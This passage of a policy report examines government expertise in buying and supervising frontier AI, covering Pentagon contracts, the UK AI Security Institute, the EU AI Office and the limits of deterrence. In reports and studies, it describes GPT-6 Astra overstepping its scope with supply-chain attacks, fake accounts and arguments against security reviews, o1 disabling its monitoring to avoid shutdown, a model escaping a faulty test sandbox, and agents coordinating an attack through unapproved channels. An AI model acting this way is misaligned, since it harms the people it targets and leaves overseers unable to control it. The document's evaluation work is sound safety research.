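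Companies build much of the AI that agencies use. Agencies said who had developed the system in about 1,600 of the 3,600 reported cases. Among those systems in full use, contractors had worked on 72 percent. In-house teams had a larger share of the projects that agencies had not yet deployed. Brookings suggests that agencies may be gaining the capacity to build their own systems, or that they may be able to build prototypes but not run them at scale.

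The records on testing are also poor. Some of the required information about managing risks is missing for more than 85 percent of the deployed systems that agencies classed as "high-impact", which means the systems are a main basis for decisions that seriously affect people. An agency may have tested a system and failed to report it, but outsiders can't tell.

### The Pentagon's contracts

Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026), in *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, analysed 1,743 federal contracts from September 2023 to March 2026 whose descriptions mention AI. The contracts had a potential value of $91.8 billion, of which the Pentagon accounted for 98.9 percent.

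Potential value is the most the government could pay if it placed every order and used every option. It had committed $7.2 billion, about 8 percent of that total. The Pentagon's share of the contracts was lower by number (76 percent) than by value, so a few contracts with very large potential values probably account for much of its share by value. The method counts the full value of a contract even if its description mentions AI only in passing, and it misses contracts that involve AI but don't use the term.

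Most of the potential value is in contracts under which the government negotiates the price of each order separately. Denford and colleagues think agencies want the flexibility to experiment while they work out what they need. This is a sensible way to buy something that changes quickly, but agencies have to specify what they want with each new order, so they need knowledgeable people throughout the contract. Agencies also awarded a significant number of contracts without competition. Denford and colleagues take this as a sign that officials thought only one company could do the work, and officials need some expertise to judge whether that is true.

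In July 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with four leading AI companies, including Anthropic. It used "other transaction agreements", which are generally exempt from the Federal Acquisition Regulation. GAO notes that such agreements can attract companies that rarely work for the government, but also risk reducing accountability and transparency.

In May 2026 the Pentagon made further agreements to use AI companies' models on its classified networks. Few outsiders can check how a model performs there, and a fault that a civilian customer would report publicly may stay secret. The Pentagon therefore has to rely more on testers with security clearances, whether they work for the Pentagon, CAISI or a contractor.

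### The Pentagon's AI office

In late 2021, the Pentagon combined several of its data and AI teams into the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which leads the department's use of AI. The Pentagon renamed it the Super Intelligence Office on 13 November 2026, according to The Vanguard USA. The renaming did not change the office's programmes, but the office had changed a good deal over the previous two years.

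MeriTalk's *DoD Moves CDAO Under Research, Engineering Arm* reports that many senior leaders and technical staff left the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) after Trump's second term began, but gives no numbers. In August 2025 the Pentagon placed the CDAO under its research and engineering arm. It also abolished the CDAO's technology directorate, which had received more than $340 million for fiscal year 2024. An official told MeriTalk that this would have "minimal mission impact" because the other directorates each had strong technical staff.

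The office has also changed leaders often. *Douglas Matty Leaving CDAO Post to Focus on Golden Dome* (Edwards, 2025) reports that Matty, who took over in April 2025, was moving to a missile-defense project that December. Cameron Stanley replaced him in January 2026. Both men had relevant experience. Matty had directed university research on AI. Stanley had led Project Maven and worked for Amazon's cloud business (ExecutiveGov, *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*). The Pentagon's new chief data officer, Gavin Kliger, is an engineer who worked for the AI company Databricks and graduated in 2020 (IT Brew, *Federal agencies picked up, shed IT execs in March*, 2026).

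Andrew Mapes, the office's deputy head, thinks the reorganisation helped. He told Federal News Network in 2026 that the office no longer has to run its own business administration and can put AI into use faster. That may be true, but adopting AI faster does not mean the office can judge what it adopts.

By late November 2026 the office's website listed only Stanley and Mapes. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who was running the Maven Smart System, a command-and-control platform built by the software company Palantir. An anonymous source said that the programme's director, appointed in August, no longer held the job and that several other senior posts were empty. The experts may still be there, but suppliers and Congress can no longer see who is responsible.

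The Pentagon cannot say how many AI experts it has either. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) found that the Pentagon had not fully defined its AI workforce or marked the relevant posts in its personnel data. It later promised to mark them by September 2026, but ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* reports that GAO's recommendation on this was still open that October.

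In the same month, GAO reported that the Responsible AI Division, the part of the office that promotes safe and accountable use of AI, had filled 3 of its 10 posts as of February 2026. Officials said they were unlikely to fill the rest during the restructuring, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). The division's department-wide council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

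GAO also surveyed officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system once it was in use, and four said their system's requirements did not match the department's principles for responsible AI, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The sample is small, and some projects were at an early stage. The division is only one small team in a department with many testers of its own. Still, the three officials who didn't know whether anyone would monitor their systems had not planned how to find out when those systems stop working well.

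### The dispute with Anthropic

Early in 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. Hegseth then labelled the company a supply chain risk, the Pentagon's term for a supplier it considers a danger to its systems. Denford and colleagues say this effectively ended Anthropic's work with the rest of the federal government too, although CAISI was still testing the company's models that summer.

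The two sides disagreed about what the Pentagon could do with the models, so the dispute is little evidence of whether it can judge how good a model is. The Pentagon seems to have found the models useful. Brookings cites Wall Street Journal reports that the Pentagon used Claude, through a contract with Palantir, in the operation that captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro.

Part of the disagreement over weapons is technical. Whether a model is reliable enough to select targets without a person depends on how often it makes mistakes and in what conditions. A buyer with reliable test results could use them to answer a supplier's objection, or might find that the supplier was right. It is not publicly known whether the Pentagon had such results.

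The Pentagon was in a stronger position to replace Anthropic than NASA was to replace North American in 1965. NASA had no alternative to North American's rocket stage, but the Pentagon had agreements with three other AI companies. The agreements of May 2026 show that it could still find companies willing to work on its classified networks. However, replacing a model takes more than signing a contract with another company. The new model may make different mistakes, so someone has to test it in each system that used the old one. Where the Pentagon got Claude through Palantir, it would also depend on Palantir to make the change.

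The Pentagon had the least success at redirecting its supplier. Anthropic understood the different terms the department wanted and refused them, so more government engineers would not have changed the outcome. The Pentagon's remedy was to stop buying. The threat of losing its business may make other companies more willing to accept its terms, but it could also make some less willing to sell to it, and the department has few suppliers of the most capable models.

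### Does a finished product need fewer experts?

Agencies can arguably buy AI without many experts. Kelman argued that a buyer need not know how to produce what it buys. Like the cookie mix that the US military stopped writing specifications for in 1996, a chatbot has many other customers, and officials can try it before they pay and switch if they dislike it. Executive orders in 2025 told agencies to buy commercial products wherever practicable and to do more of their buying through GSA.

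Central buying also makes better use of scarce experts. GSA runs the USAi platform, which gives agencies access to several companies' models. GSA staff run the same tests on the models over time, partly to see whether a new version is worth its often much higher price. One competent team can do this for dozens of agencies, so they don't each need their own.

The argument works well for a chatbot that helps officials draft letters, but less well when how a product performs depends on the agency's own data and decisions. A general test at GSA would not have shown FEMA that a program confused different types of dwelling, or shown VA which errors in a benefits claim matter most. An agency may also have to keep testing, because vendors update their models and a model's performance can decline as conditions change. Officials in charge of some of the most sophisticated systems told GAO that the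 quality of the vendor's continuing service mattered more than the quality of the algorithm.

Agencies sometimes receive AI that nobody specified. For example, GSA bought a program for tracking building maintenance, and the vendor added a chatbot that GSA had not asked for. GSA got a new feature quickly, and the risk is probably small for building maintenance. But an agency that receives AI this way may have no contract terms about how well it should work.

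Buying a finished model also gives the government little influence over what the developer does next. The $7.2 billion that agencies committed over about two and a half years is roughly $2.9 billion a year, while Denford and colleagues cite a forecast of $2.52 trillion for worldwide AI spending in 2026. Their $7.2 billion figure leaves out contracts that don't mention AI, but even ten times that amount would be only about 1 percent of the forecast spending. The government had trouble directing the companies that made nuclear warheads even though it was the only lawful customer.

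## The UK and EU bodies that test and supervise AI models

In 2023 the UK government set out to hire enough specialists to test the most capable AI models itself, but it has not given them any legal power over the developers. The European Union passed a law that lets its officials inspect, restrict and fine developers, and then struggled to hire people who could evaluate a model.

### Building AISI from nothing

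Rishi Sunak's government set up a taskforce on frontier AI in 2023 and turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November. The next government renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2025. It started with £100 million, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. AISI reports that it hired 23 researchers between October 2023 and February 2024, and that its technical team had more than 30 members by May. By August 2025 it had about 250 staff, about 90 of them technical. The press has estimated its budget at $80 million to $90 million a year, at least eight times CAISI's regular appropriation.

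AISI could grow this fast partly because the government freed it from some of the usual rules. It pays more than the civil service normally does, and for many technical jobs it can hire people of nearly any nationality. Ian Hogarth, its chair, told Transformer that AISI could act like "great startups within government".

Pay is unlikely to be AISI's main attraction, because technical staff at the top companies can earn more than a million dollars a year. Geoffrey Irving still left Google DeepMind for AISI, and Jade Leung came from OpenAI. By autumn 2025 Leung was also advising the prime minister on AI. That gave at least one of the institute's experts direct access to the person in charge, which the engineers who warned about the space shuttle and the Coast Guard's patrol boats did not have.

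AISI also draws on the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises organisations on defending their computers and is part of GCHQ, the UK's signals-intelligence agency. AISI measures what models can do, and the NCSC turns the results into advice. The NCSC has also helped check the design of AISI's tests, so AISI doesn't have to employ every kind of security specialist itself.

### Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated network

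In April 2026 AISI published results from its tests of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced on 7 April. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model solved 73 percent of expert-level "capture-the-flag" puzzles, which require breaking into a system and retrieving hidden text. No model could solve any puzzle at that level before April 2025.

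Each puzzle tests only a few skills, whereas a real intrusion links dozens of steps across many machines. AISI had therefore built The Last Ones, a cyber range that simulates a company's network for models to attack. An attacker needs 32 steps to go from first exploring the network to controlling it completely, which AISI estimates would take people 20 hours. AISI gave Mythos Preview ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.

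Mythos Preview was the first model to take over the network, succeeding in 3 of the 10 attempts. It completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. But the network had no active defenders, and the test did not penalize the model for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

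AISI then received a newer version of the model. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that this version completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. Ten attempts are too few to show that it was better at this task, because a gap at least this large would appear in about a quarter of such comparisons even if both versions were equally good. The newer version also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. This is firmer evidence of what it could do, because no model had completed that range before.

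The models were also becoming too capable for AISI's tests. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could reliably complete was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview then solved the six longest tasks in the set on every attempt, so the set could no longer measure the limit of its abilities. AISI has had to keep building harder cyber ranges.

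| Range | What it simulates | First models to solve it | When AISI reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | A small, weakly defended company network | Mythos Preview, 3 of 10 attempts | April 2026 |
| Cooling Tower | A network that includes industrial control systems | A newer Mythos Preview, 3 of 10 attempts | May 2026 |
| Zero Energy | A research company's network with strong protections and no planted way in | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, every completed run | December 2026 |

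AISI spent five months building the cybersecurity test Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts. A typical attempt cost $168, and all 12 cost roughly $2,000, so skilled people's time is scarcer than computing power for this kind of test. Automated searches for ways around a model's safeguards take far more computing power, as OpenAI's spending on GPT-5.6 shows.

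AISI also needed outside help, and still made a mistake. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the American company SpecterOps helped to build the Zero Energy range and that the NCSC helped to review its security. AISI itself disclosed that a wrongly configured router had given the models an easier start than it intended.

AISI tested Mythos Preview on its own ranges and compared the results with its own records of earlier models, so officials did not have to rely on Anthropic's account of how much the model had improved. AISI describes the April work as testing before deployment, but does not say on what terms Anthropic provided the model. Neither of its posts mentions any change Anthropic made as a result. Their practical advice, to install security updates, control who has access and keep good logs, is for organisations that might be attacked.

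### GPT-6 Astra and the supply-chain attacks

An accident in AISI's own tests led to its work on GPT-6 Astra. AISI's *Incident Report* says that during a routine cyber evaluation in July 2026, AI agents took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". AISI had given the agents live internet access and switched off some of their safety filters to see what they could do. OpenAI says AISI identified 19 such events, two of which involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The rest involved another company's models. AISI later examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack, which hides malicious code in software that the target uses.

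The institute had failed to contain a test meant to find dangerous behaviour, but it published what happened, tightened its security and used the incident to design a new test. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes how the new test worked.

1. The researchers had an AI model write 100 scenarios. In each, the tested model has to solve a hard cybersecurity challenge on a specified network, its earlier attempts have failed, and the internet seems to be available by accident.
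2. Most scenarios began with a summary of the model's work so far, of the kind a model writes when it runs out of room for the full record. This let the researchers test how a model behaves late in a long task without running the whole task.
3. Another model, usually Anthropic's Opus 5, simulated the environment and made up a reply to every command. Nothing reached a real network.
4. The researchers ran each scenario five times, for up to 200 turns. AI models graded the results, and people checked the grading.

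Astra tried to deliver malicious code to an outside software project in 29 percent of runs, compared with 6 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. Astra first created fake identities and made harmless contributions to win the developers' trust. In some runs it used fake accounts to argue against security reviews that had correctly identified the danger.

Astra behaved much better with clearer instructions. In the ten scenarios where it had behaved worst in early tests, it carried out the most serious step in 26 of 50 runs. After the researchers added one sentence saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, it did so in 4 of 49. In these scenarios, Astra asked for permission in 82 percent of runs and always got the same automatic reply, which told it to use its best judgement. It treated this reply as permission in 44 percent of runs.

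The researchers asked for scenarios likely to provoke the behaviour, so the 29 percent figure does not estimate how often Astra would do this in ordinary use. Astra may also have attacked more readily because it suspected its targets were simulated, and Souly and colleagues think this could explain part of the difference between the models. However, Astra could not reliably tell what was real. It once claimed that a 64-character string had only 63 characters and took this as a sign that the string was fake. It also attacked targets it had earlier described as probably real.

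OpenAI gave AISI unusually deep access to Astra. AISI tested the model before its public release, with the filters that block cyberattacks switched off, and could read its full chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. Private testers can get less access. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with Astra and could see its chain of thought on two of them. OpenAI decides how much access each tester gets, and it could have refused AISI.

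AISI's findings contradicted part of OpenAI's card, which describes Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. The card's evidence included a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks. According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, Astra received 34 flags for more serious misbehaviour and Sol 73. Both results may be correct, since Astra may behave better than Sol in everyday programming and worse when it is stuck on a hacking challenge. OpenAI's users mostly give it everyday programming work, but the hacking challenge is closer to how the year's real incidents happened.

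OpenAI did publish AISI's early results in the card. Astra carried out the behaviour in 60 of 499 runs, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out the internet more clearly. These figures come from an older, less realistic version of the test, so they cannot be compared with the 29 percent. OpenAI put them in the alignment section and left them out of its opening list of the most important safety points. Its summary of AISI's test also gave no figures for earlier models, so readers could not see that Astra did worse than its predecessor. AISI published that comparison on 28 September, 25 days after the release.

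It is not clear that AISI's findings changed anything before the release. OpenAI launched Astra with a new system that monitors it for misaligned behaviour, and such monitoring is one of the defences AISI recommends. But OpenAI says it based the system on one it already used internally, and its account of AISI's tests mentions no change made in response. The early results may still have made OpenAI more cautious in ways it has not described.

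### Influence on companies and on the British government

AISI works with developers under voluntary agreements, which can produce real changes when the company wants them. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says that working with the two governments' testers strengthened its safeguards, including those against biological misuse. In their reports on GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable, developers also credit AISI with finding several vulnerabilities.

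According to the UK Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time AISI's testers needed to find a general way around a model's safety rules rose about 40-fold between one generation of models and the next, from minutes to several hours. AISI probably contributed to this increase, but developers have their own reasons to improve their safeguards, and the figure doesn't show how much was due to AISI. Its testers could still get past the safeguards of every system they tried.

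A finding can also be useful to the government even if the developer doesn't change the model. AISI shared the Zero Energy results with the prime minister before publishing them on 1 December 2026, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. The NCSC published a response the same day, advising organisations to take offline any systems they can't scan, patch or monitor, and to deal with vulnerabilities within hours instead of days (Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*). Without AISI, the NCSC would have had to base such advice largely on what developers chose to report.

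By then, OpenAI had been selling GPT-6.2 Astra for two weeks. The company said that AISI had tested a pre-release version, and that the public version had stricter safeguards and required extra security checks for wider access. That answer is reasonable because AISI had measured what the model could do with its safeguards off. But OpenAI alone decided that the safeguards were good enough, and AISI could not have delayed the release if it had disagreed.

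An institute that depends on companies for access has a reason to avoid offending them. So far, AISI does not seem to have lost access to OpenAI's models by criticising them. It published its unflattering results on Astra in September and tested a pre-release version of the next model within about two months. One case is weak evidence, and OpenAI also benefits from being able to say that a respected government body has tested its models.

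AISI has also begun to say what it wants from developers, which is a smart buyer's first task. In October 2026 it published its view of the technical practices that developers most urgently need, though companies are free to ignore it.

### Staffing the EU AI Office

The European Commission, the EU's executive, created its AI Office by a decision of January 2024, according to the OECD. The Commission expected the office to have more than 140 staff when it started work that June (Law Society of Ireland's *EU's AI office to employ more than 140* (2024)). In autumn 2025, Transformer reported that it had more than 125. In 2026, about two years after that planned start, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told a member of the European Parliament that the office now had more than 140 (Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*).

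Only part of the office supervises advanced models. Some of its six units promote European AI, and its staff include lawyers, economists and assistants. Virkkunen said that more than 40 people worked in the AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, had argued in December 2024 that the safety and compliance units alone needed at least 200 people.

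Transformer describes several obstacles to hiring. Job advertisements listed lightly taxed salaries of $55,000 to $120,000 a year, and rigid pay scales left little room to offer more. Recruitment took months, and some applicants accepted other jobs while they waited. Staff must be EU citizens, and there is informal pressure to balance nationalities. Many of Europe's AI specialists had already moved to the United States or preferred to work in cities like London and Paris. At least two of the office's employees left for AISI in 2025, though one of the safety unit's best-known early recruits had come from there.

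The office also found it hard to fill its most senior technical posts. Applications for lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, but that post and the post of head of the safety unit were both still vacant in autumn 2025. *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*, by Petropoulos and Reddel, urged the Commission not to appoint an existing official as adviser. They argued that the adviser would strongly influence hiring, and that an office without a well-qualified leader would find it hard to attract other scientists.

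In July 2026 the office advertised for more staff for its safety and compliance units. The contracts were for one year and can be extended to six years in total (European Commission, 2026). Six years is long enough to become good at the job, but the office then loses the person. By comparison, some project directors at the Hanford nuclear site need up to ten years just to qualify.

The Commission can also get outside expertise. The EU's AI Act provides for a scientific panel of independent experts, who can formally alert the office if they suspect a model poses a serious risk. The Commission has appointed 60 people to the panel for two-year terms starting in June 2026, according to FoxxeLabs' *EU AI Act Enforcement Takes Shape*. The act also lets the Commission appoint independent experts, including panel members, to evaluate a model on its behalf.

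This resembles the outside reviews at the Energy Department's Office of Science, which rely on specialists who usually don't work for the contractor under review. Independent experts on frontier models are harder to find because many of the best work for a developer or recently did.

### The Commission's powers and their use

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and information. If those are not enough to judge whether a company complies, or if the Commission needs to investigate a serious risk, it can evaluate the model and demand access to it, including its source code. It can then require the company to comply, reduce the risk, or restrict or withdraw the model.

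For these companies, the maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. (The 7 percent that Transformer mentions applies to banned uses of AI.) A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million. But if officials had only a one in twenty chance of noticing a breach, the expected fine would be at most €30 million, which a company might accept in order to release a leading model a few weeks earlier.

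The act also makes some of the Commission's authority depend on its expertise. The Commission can order a company to reduce a systemic risk (one that could cause large-scale harm across the EU) only if the Commission's evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". It would therefore need people who could test the model and defend their conclusions in court. Howard Lutnick needed no published evaluation to make Anthropic withdraw two models within hours. The EU requirement makes the Commission's powers slower to use, but it also gives some protection against a decision based on a misunderstanding.

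In the first known use of its powers, the Commission sent formal information requests to more than 30 providers of general-purpose models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, on 29 August 2026, according to Forkast. The questions covered safety, security, copyright and transparency. The Commission had issued no fines by early September, which is to be expected in the first month because, under the act, information requests normally come before an evaluation.

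The timing of the office's recruitment makes a wave of enforcement in the last quarter of 2026 unlikely. Applications closed on 8 September, and if hiring still took months, few of the new staff would have started before the end of the year. Forkast, which mixes reporting with its own analysis, expected such a wave and cited the recruitment as a sign of it.

### How far the contrast holds

It is mostly fair to say that AISI has expertise but no authority. It cannot compel a developer to act, although its access to the prime minister and the NCSC gives it more influence than a private testing firm would have. Its expertise is real but uneven, since it lost control of one test and badly misjudged how long another would last. The AI Office could be described as having authority but limited expertise.

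The AI Office's safety unit has more than 40 staff. That is enough to do useful work, since AISI's technical team was smaller in May 2024, when AISI published tests of leading models' abilities in hacking, chemistry and biology. But AISI can choose which models and dangers to study, while the office has to supervise more than 30 providers, or roughly one for every member of the safety unit. Its authority is also largely untried, because asking for information is the mildest of its powers.

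The two bodies could partly complement each other. AISI can't demand OpenAI's own data on the behaviour it tested, but its comparison of Astra with Sol would give the Commission good grounds to do so. OpenAI could reply that AISI had switched off the safeguards that European customers' models have. The Commission would then need its own staff who could tell whether those safeguards would have stopped the attacks.

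## How frontier AI differs from rockets, reactors and weapons

AISI and the EU's AI Office supervise products that no government ordered. NASA wrote the requirements for the Saturn V, and the US Navy paid for two kinds of submarine reactor and could compare them. Frontier AI developers chose what to build, used mostly private money, and sell mostly to private customers, so lessons from rockets and reactors may not apply to them. These differences weaken a government's position in some ways and strengthen it in others.

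### Sellers and customers

Resource-dependence theory, which Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik set out in *The External Control of Organizations* (1978), helps to sort these differences. It holds that one organisation has power over another if the other needs what it provides and can't easily get it elsewhere. In one of their case studies, managers in Israel said how much return they would give up to invest in a development area that the government had created. Managers whose firms relied on the government for a larger share of their sales said they would give up more, though they might have behaved differently with real money.

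Huitink's *Three Essays on Public Procurement* (2017) applies the theory to government contracts, concentrating on the number of alternative sellers and the share of a seller's revenue that comes from the government. A threat to replace a seller is more believable when there are more alternatives, and a seller has more to lose by taking advantage of the government when the government provides a larger share of its revenue. Huitink offers these as hypotheses for others to test, so they can be used to order the cases but are not evidence about them.

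| Purchase | Sellers | The government as a customer | Judging the product by using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts for nuclear warheads | Often a single plant | The only lawful one | Hardly possible |
| Second stage of the Saturn V | One | The only one | Risky, since a failure could destroy the rocket |
| Nuclear submarines in the 1970s | Two private yards | The only one | Risky, since a failure could sink the ship |
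| Cookie mix for the military | Many | One of many | Easy |
| Frontier AI models | Several | One of many | Easy for everyday tasks, hard for rare dangers |

In the table's first two columns, frontier AI is closer to cookie mix than to warheads, because the government can choose among suppliers but none of them depends on its business. The Pentagon's July 2025 agreements were worth up to $200 million per company. If the Pentagon spent the full amount in one year, it would provide 1 percent of the revenue of a company with $20 billion in annual sales.

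Huitink expects that having several sellers at the start makes a buyer less likely to get stuck with the one it chose, and that a seller that depends on the buyer is less likely to exploit a vague contract. If he is right, a government that buys AI has some protection against getting stuck but very little against a supplier that reads a vague contract in its own favour. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is a loose example, because the department's terms were clear enough. The department could turn to three other companies but could not make Anthropic accept those terms.

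But a supplier that depends on the government does not always obey it. Electric Boat relied on the Navy's orders but could still press its claims for extra money, because the Navy needed the submarines just as badly. A company that doesn't need the government's money may still want to influence its rules. Scott and Davis, in a textbook account of the theory, note that larger firms are better able to influence other organisations, including regulators. The standard for judging bypasses that Anthropic is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft and Google could influence government rules in this way.

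Competition gives officials another source of information. Rival developers have both the expertise and the incentive to expose each other's malpractice, as Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson point out in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.) The US government learned about Fable 5's weakness from Amazon, for example. But rivals have little reason to expose a fault that their own models share.

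### What is harder to know about a model

A government that commissions a technology usually employs some of the first people to understand it. The Manhattan Project was a government programme, and NASA took over von Braun's rocket engineers from the Army. According to *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026), the government defined the field of space launch before companies entered it and was then their dominant early customer. The US government has no comparable group that built earlier frontier models, so it must hire people from the developers or learn from the outside.

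Officials can't learn everything the developers know from documents. Building a good model involves thousands of small decisions about which data to use, why a training run is failing and which ideas to drop, and people learn to make them by doing the work. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report by the consultancy Gladstone AI, claims that one expert could pass on certain training secrets to another in ten minutes and save billions of dollars and months of experiments. If so, the government could learn them quickly too, but only by sending an expert. Similarly, Marshall's engineers could improve North American's welding because they had welded a similar stage themselves.

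Models also change faster than governments hire. Rickover's office spent three decades on one kind of machine. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July 2026, began to release GPT-6 Astra eight weeks later, and was selling GPT-6.2 Astra by the middle of November. An official who joined in July to study one model would have been two models behind by Christmas. What the official had learned about that model's particular weaknesses would be out of date, though knowing how attackers break into networks or how to design a fair test would still be useful.

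Even the developers can't fully predict what their models will do. Gladstone AI describes a test in which OpenAI's 2024 model o1-preview had to retrieve hidden text from an isolated piece of software. The software failed to start because the testers had made a mistake. The model scanned the network, found a second mistake that gave it control of the host machine, and used this to start a new copy of the software that printed the text. Nobody had told it to do this. Much more serious surprises followed in 2026. Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* mentions that hundreds of OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, used message boards nobody had approved to coordinate an attack on the AI company Hugging Face.

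It is hard to write a specification without reliable predictions. An inspector could measure whether the edges of a weld on the S-II lined up within the permitted limit. By contrast, in an Apollo Research experiment cited by Gladstone AI, o1 tried to disable its monitoring in 2 percent of cases when it had reason to think that its developers were monitoring it and would shut it down for pursuing its goal. Officials have no accepted limit to compare that figure with.

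Hiring experts would not settle the matter, because experts disagree. Gladstone AI asked 12 current and former researchers at frontier developers how likely people were to lose control of an AI much more capable than themselves, and typical answers ranged from 10 to 80 percent. The closest earlier case is the dispute over Hanford's mixers. The Energy Department needed to know enough to recognise that the question was still open, which took less knowledge than answering it would have.

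### What is easier to check

Other differences favour the government. An official can find out whether a model can take over a company's network without knowing how to train one. AISI has done this for several models it could not have built, which supports Kelman's view of what a buyer needs to know. The testers do need to understand hacking or biology, and how a model such as GPT-6 Astra may behave differently when it detects signs of a test.

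Copies of a model are also cheap to examine. When North American's crew burst a hydrogen tank in Mississippi, NASA lost a whole test stage. A tester can run the same model hundreds of times and still have it at the end. If a model misbehaves in a fraction r of runs, and the runs are independent of each other, the chance of seeing the misbehaviour at least once in n runs is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ.

A fault that appears in 1 percent of runs has a 95 percent chance of showing up at least once in 300 runs. A typical attempt on AISI's hardest cyber range costs $168, and 300 runs at that price would cost about $50,000. Simpler tests cost far less.

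To have the same chance of seeing a fault that occurs once in a million runs, a tester needs about three million runs, or roughly $500 million at that price. A popular model may do more than a million tasks in a day, so its users could run into the fault long before a government did. The calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use and that testers recognise the fault when they see it.

NASA could ground a rocket, but nobody can recall a model once someone has stolen or published its weights (the numbers, produced by training, that make the model work), because they are so easy to copy. A government therefore has to find serious faults earlier than a buyer of rockets would, although it can look for them more cheaply.

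### Authority in place of expertise

Unlike other customers, a state can license developers, block a release, control exports or take over a company along with its staff. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) describes how a US president might do much of this under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government control the distribution of materials and compel companies to accept defense contracts. If the government claimed most of the computing power, nobody else could train a frontier model, even without a formal ban.

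On this view, a government can dominate an industry it doesn't understand. It can refuse every release until the company proves the model is safe, and leave the company to work out how to prove it. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* argues that states have taken authority over the national security uses of every technology that changed the balance of power, whoever invented it. In *Soft Nationalization*, Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke expect the US government to meet nearly all its security aims by combining smaller measures, with total nationalisation as a last resort.

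If they are right, the smart-buyer argument may matter much less for AI than it did for rockets. NASA couldn't simply order North American to succeed, but with AI, stopping a dangerous model may be enough. The counterargument rests on three premises: an order has to specify what the company must do, someone has to check that the company obeys, and the company's staff can leave or influence which options officials see.

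Officials need little knowledge to order a company to stop. Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic worked within hours, although by the company's account it didn't explain what was wrong. It is much harder to order a company to make a model safe enough, because someone has to decide how safe that is. Even if the company has to prove that its model is safe enough, officials need expertise to judge the proof. They could reject every application without any expertise, but the country would then lose the safe models as well as the dangerous ones.

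A government must also know who gives the order. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (2026) concludes that White House officials, intelligence agencies, cloud providers and developers seem to have improvised the decision about Fable 5 together. It adds that if Washington can change access to American models unpredictably, foreign customers may prefer Chinese models with published weights, which US officials cannot switch off.

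**Someone has to check compliance.** A threat deters a company only if d × p > s, where d is the chance of catching a breach, p the penalty and s the gain from the breach. A threat of seizure makes p very large. Schneier's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* mentions talk of trillion-dollar valuations when the two companies filed to go public in June 2026. Suppose the owners would lose $1 trillion, and skipping a safety test would gain them $100 million. Officials would then need to catch just over one breach in 10,000 to deter them.

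But companies may not believe such a threat. If they see only a 1 percent chance that the government would carry it out, the expected penalty for a detected breach falls to $10 billion, and officials have to catch more than one breach in 100 to deter them. Competition makes suppliers easier to replace, but it also gives them more to gain by rushing. If a company could gain another $10 billion by beating a rival to market, even catching every breach would not deter it.

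Large penalties fail in another way if officials can't tell a breach from honest work. Let f be the chance that they punish a company that has done nothing wrong. The company then expects to lose f × p even if it obeys, so the threat works only when

(d − f) × p > s.

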